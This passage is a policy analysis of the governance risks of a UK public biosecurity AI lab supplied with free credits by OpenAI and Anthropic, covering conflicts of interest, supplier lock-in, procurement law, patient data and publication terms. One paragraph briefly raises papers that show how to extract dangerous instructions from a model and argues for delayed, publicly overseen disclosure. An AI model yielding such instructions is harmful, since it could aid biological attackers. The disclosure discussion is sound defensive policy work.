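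Sponsorship can also affect which questions researchers ask. Fabbri and colleagues (2018) reviewed 36 studies of corporate influence on research agendas and found that companies tended to favour questions about products they could sell. The Lab will have plenty of free tokens and much less cash, so it may favour projects that use a lot of AI over equally useful ones that don't. For example, better hospital ventilation might prevent more infections than another tool for analysing sewage data, but the Lab would need cash to pay for it.

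The government can reply that public money covers the Lab's salaries and all its other cash costs. This is an important protection, because a scientist who offended Anthropic would still get paid. The suppliers are also rivals, so OpenAI would probably not object if the Lab found a fault in Claude. Their rivalry offers less protection on regulation, because both may prefer lighter rules.

AISI, not the Lab, is responsible for testing frontier models. In a parliamentary answer on 3 December, published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said that AISI continued to test the most capable models before deployment. AISI also relies on companies for access, yet it has found serious faults in their models and published some of them, which is good evidence that a dependent organisation can still criticise its suppliers. But the two bodies' work will overlap if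 the Lab studies threats that AI makes possible, and the government has not explained where AISI's work will end and the Lab's will begin.

Individual staff and advisers can also have conflicts of interest. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. The Star reported in 2026 that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023. At that valuation, a £10,000 stake from early 2023 would be worth £2.25 million, ignoring the effect of new shares. The Lab wants to recruit from industry, so some candidates may own shares worth far more than their new salaries. If it makes them all sell, it will lose some good applicants. If it doesn't, it will have to keep them away from decisions about those companies, which could be difficult in a small organisation where most projects use the companies'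 models.

Shortly before the government announced the Lab, Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised a similar problem at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, had taken a senior role at Anthropic and intended to keep his ARIA post. In a letter of 4 September, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how ARIA would protect commercially valuable information, and whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by having the person step out of particular decisions. The Lab will face the same questions when it appoints its scientific advisory committee, which will include people from industry.

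### Lock-in

Lock-in means a customer stays with a supplier because leaving would take too much money or work. Changing the model behind a simple chatbot may take only a few lines of code, but replacing one in a tested research tool is harder. Suppose the Lab builds an outbreak-warning agent on Claude, adjusts its instructions over several months and measures its false alarm rate on two years of samples. A GPT model might respond differently to the same instructions, so the Lab would have to repeat much of the testing.

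The Lab itself could probably afford to switch. If it had 20 such tools and moving each one took two people three months, the work would take ten person-years. At £120,000 a year per person, that would cost £1.2 million, or a little over 1% of the Lab's public funding. But the Lab is supposed to build tools for other organisations, and a health agency with no spare engineers might keep paying the original supplier even if a better model came along.

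Free supply could lead to paid contracts. R&D World reported that OpenAI launched its Rosalind Biodefense programme while expanding its business with the US government, including distribution through Amazon's government cloud. OpenAI says the programme is meant to help people building society's defences. It may sincerely want that and also hope to gain customers.

The National Health Service is a British example. In March 2020, the American data company Palantir began work on the NHS's Covid-19 data store for £1. That December, it received a two-year contract worth about £23 million through a list of approved suppliers, without a new open competition. In 2023, a group led by Palantir won a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years to provide a national data platform. NHS England held a competition for this contract, and Palantir may have made the best offer, but by then it had spent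 more than three years learning how the NHS's data worked.

### How procurement law treats free services

British procurement law does little to control a gift like this. Under the Procurement Act 2023, a public contract is one for goods, services or works supplied "for pecuniary interest", meaning the supplier gets something of economic value in return. If a company gives the Lab credits and gets nothing back, there is no public contract, so the Lab doesn't need to invite competing offers, however large the gift.

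The European Court of Justice considered a similar question in *Tax-Fin-Lex* (2020). A company had offered Slovenia's interior ministry a legal database for €0, hoping the contract would help it win other customers. The court decided that this hope was too uncertain to count as payment. British courts no longer have to follow new European rulings, but by the same reasoning, publicity and the chance of later sales would probably not turn the Lab's credits into a public contract. A promise to buy from OpenAI afterwards, or to give it exclusive use of valuable data, might well do so.

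Procurement rules should matter more when the credits run out. A public body normally has to hold a competition for contracts above a threshold, which is about £135,000 for central government and £208,000 for most other public bodies, including VAT. Both figures are low compared with the Lab's likely spending. Under one exception, however, a public body can buy more from its existing supplier without a competition if a different product would be incompatible and cause disproportionate technical difficulties. So if the Lab came to depend on one company's model while it was free, that dependence could later help to justify a paid contract without competition.

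The Act may not even cover the Lab. It applies to non-commercial bodies that are "wholly or mainly" publicly funded or under public control. If the companies' credits count as funding at face value, most of the Lab's funding will be private. The Act would probably still cover the Lab if ministers appointed most of its board, but the Lab would then be less independent of government. The simplest solution would be for the government to require the Lab to follow the Act whatever its legal status.

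### What the competition authority found about cloud customers

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British competition law, found in its final decision of July 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers who rent computing from cloud companies switched provider each year. Cloud companies charged customers to move their data out, and differences between the companies' systems made it hard to move software. The CMA concluded that these barriers harmed competition.

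The CMA did not reach the same conclusion about free credits. It also examined discounts for customers who commit to a minimum level of spending and did not find that they harmed competition. France's competition authority was more worried about credits, warning in 2023 that large free allowances could tie start-ups to the biggest cloud companies because smaller rivals could not afford to match the offers.

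Switching language models should be easier than switching cloud providers, because a language model's customer usually keeps its own data and sends only what each request needs. The CMA's findings would apply more directly if OpenAI's "compute" is space in a particular cloud. The Lab might then store years of sequencing data there and have to pay to move it when the credits end.

With credits from two rival companies, the Lab can test every important tool on both GPT and Claude models without spending cash. It can also make its software portable by keeping the instructions, data and tests separate from the code that calls a particular model. It can use open-weight models too, which anyone can download and run. Together, these options make permanent dependence on one supplier fairly unlikely.

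OpenAI and Anthropic will still have an advantage over other companies. If a third company's model is slightly better, the Lab will have to pay for it, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are free. The two companies' usual terms may also hinder an open-weight fallback, because both have generally barred customers from using their models' answers to train competing models. If the Lab wants to use Claude's best analyses to train a small model for hospitals, it should ask Anthropic for permission first.

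### Data, ownership and publication

Some of the Lab's data may be sensitive even if it reveals little about any individual. The UK government has been testing new ways of sequencing patients' samples and wastewater in both health and security settings. Wastewater from a whole town doesn't usually identify anyone, but the Lab should probably keep data from defence sites off the companies' systems.

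Samples from patients also raise a privacy problem. Software can remove the patient's own DNA, but a rare infection combined with an age, a hospital and a date may still identify someone. British data protection law gives health information extra protection, and a company that processes it for the Lab must have a contract limiting what it does with the data. OpenAI and Anthropic have said that by default they don't train models on what business customers send through their APIs, but they may keep some of it for a time to check for misuse. Storing the data in Britain would not fully solve the problem, because American courts can order American companies to hand over data they control abroad.

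DeepMind, one of the Lab's partners, has been involved in a dispute about patient data before. In 2017, the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, found that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken that law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used the records to test an app that warned doctors about kidney injury. The Commissioner held the trust responsible, not DeepMind, and said patients had not been properly informed. The Lab would likewise be responsible for the data it shared, even if a company had offered its help for free and the purpose was good.

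Ownership of the results should be easier to settle, because British universities and companies negotiate it all the time. The government publishes model contracts for this, the Lambert toolkit, which differ in who owns the results and who may use them. The Lab could start from one in which it owns the results and the company gets a non-exclusive licence. Even if DeepMind's scientists did much of the inventing, the Lab should keep the right to let any manufacturer make a vaccine or test in an emergency.

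Publication is harder, because companies that support research often want to see the results before they are published. Kasenda and colleagues (2016) studied the protocols of 647 clinical trials with industry involvement. Of the 456 that described a publication agreement, 86% gave the company a right to review or reject papers before publication. A short review can be useful because it lets a company correct mistakes, remove trade secrets or apply for a patent. But a right to reject papers would make the Lab's findings about its suppliers hard to trust.

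Publishing everything would also be risky in biosecurity, because a paper explaining exactly how to get dangerous instructions from a model could help an attacker. The company may be the first to notice this danger, but it also has an interest in hiding the flaw. It would be better for the Lab to send such papers to AISI or another public body, which could ask the company for advice but decide for itself what should be published. The Lab could then publish the general finding promptly and hold back the details until the company had fixed the flaw.

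### What people have said about the companies' role

The Lab's company backing has drawn very little public criticism. Most available comments are about the whole AI funding package or AI companies in general, and the companies backing the Lab have said almost nothing about it.

Black Country Radio's *UK pledges to spend £600m to defend against AI health and security* (2026), a Sky News report, carried two reactions. Jordan Cummins of the CBI, a business group, welcomed the government's emphasis on security and trust. The Conservatives' AI spokesman, Ben Spencer, asked ministers to rule out aligning with EU rules in ways that would restrict access to "vital US technology". He was therefore more worried about Britain having too little access to American AI than about depending on it too much. Neither discussed the Lab's suppliers.

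Other MPs have been tougher on the companies. Ten days before the Lab's launch, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced a long-term inquiry in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It had just questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, partly about their work with AISI. Its chair, Liam Byrne, said "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control". The committee has not announced plans to examine the Lab, but the inquiry would be a natural place to ask for the contracts.

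No biosecurity research group or civil society organisation appears to have published a detailed response to the companies' role. They may approve, or they may see little to assess until the government publishes the terms. Some also have ties to the companies. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, is one of the groups receiving OpenAI's biosecurity grants, and told Scientific American it would use its tokens to help tag information for analysis. An Anthropic employee, Anjali Gopal, signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* alongside researchers from universities, charities and other companies.

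Such ties are normal and often useful in a small field, and there is no sign that they have stopped anyone from speaking. But they make it risky to treat a lack of criticism as an endorsement. The most useful critics may be people who understand the subject and don't expect to need the companies' credits, such as auditors or scientists in neighbouring fields.

### Terms that would protect the Lab

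**Publishing the agreements** would help most, because outsiders could then check the other protections. Public bodies covered by the Procurement Act must generally publish any contract worth more than £5 million, with sensitive parts removed. A £100 million gift isn't covered because it isn't a purchase. As an independent non-profit, the Lab may also fall outside the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request documents from public bodies. The companies could reasonably ask to keep security details and special prices private, but not the length of the agreement or the rules on publication.

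The Lab should have the right to publish without a supplier's approval, even when the results are bad for that supplier. The supplier could have 30 days to point out errors and confidential information, or longer if it needed to fix a dangerous flaw. The agreement should also bar the supplier from reducing the Lab's credits or access because of what the Lab publishes. This would be hard to enforce if the supplier gave another reason for the reduction, but it would at least have to explain itself.

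When the Lab studies how dangerous a supplier's model is, it should go further and buy the tokens with public money. A few hundred thousand pounds would pay for a substantial study. The Lab could also exclude staff who own shares in the company and ask AISI to check the results.

The Lab should publish how much credit it uses from each company every year, and state in every paper which models the authors used and who paid for them. Medical journals already ask for similar declarations. The Lab should also publish its staff's and advisers' financial interests in AI companies, at least for those who choose suppliers or advise ministers.

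To stay free to switch suppliers, the Lab needs agreements with no exclusivity, no minimum use and no promise to buy later. It should be able to take its data, instructions and test results with it, and its partners should be able to run its tools on another company's model. Once a year, it could run its most important tools on a rival model and record how well they work. It should also set aside some cash for other suppliers. Even £1 million a year would let it test promising alternatives and better judge what the free credits are worth.
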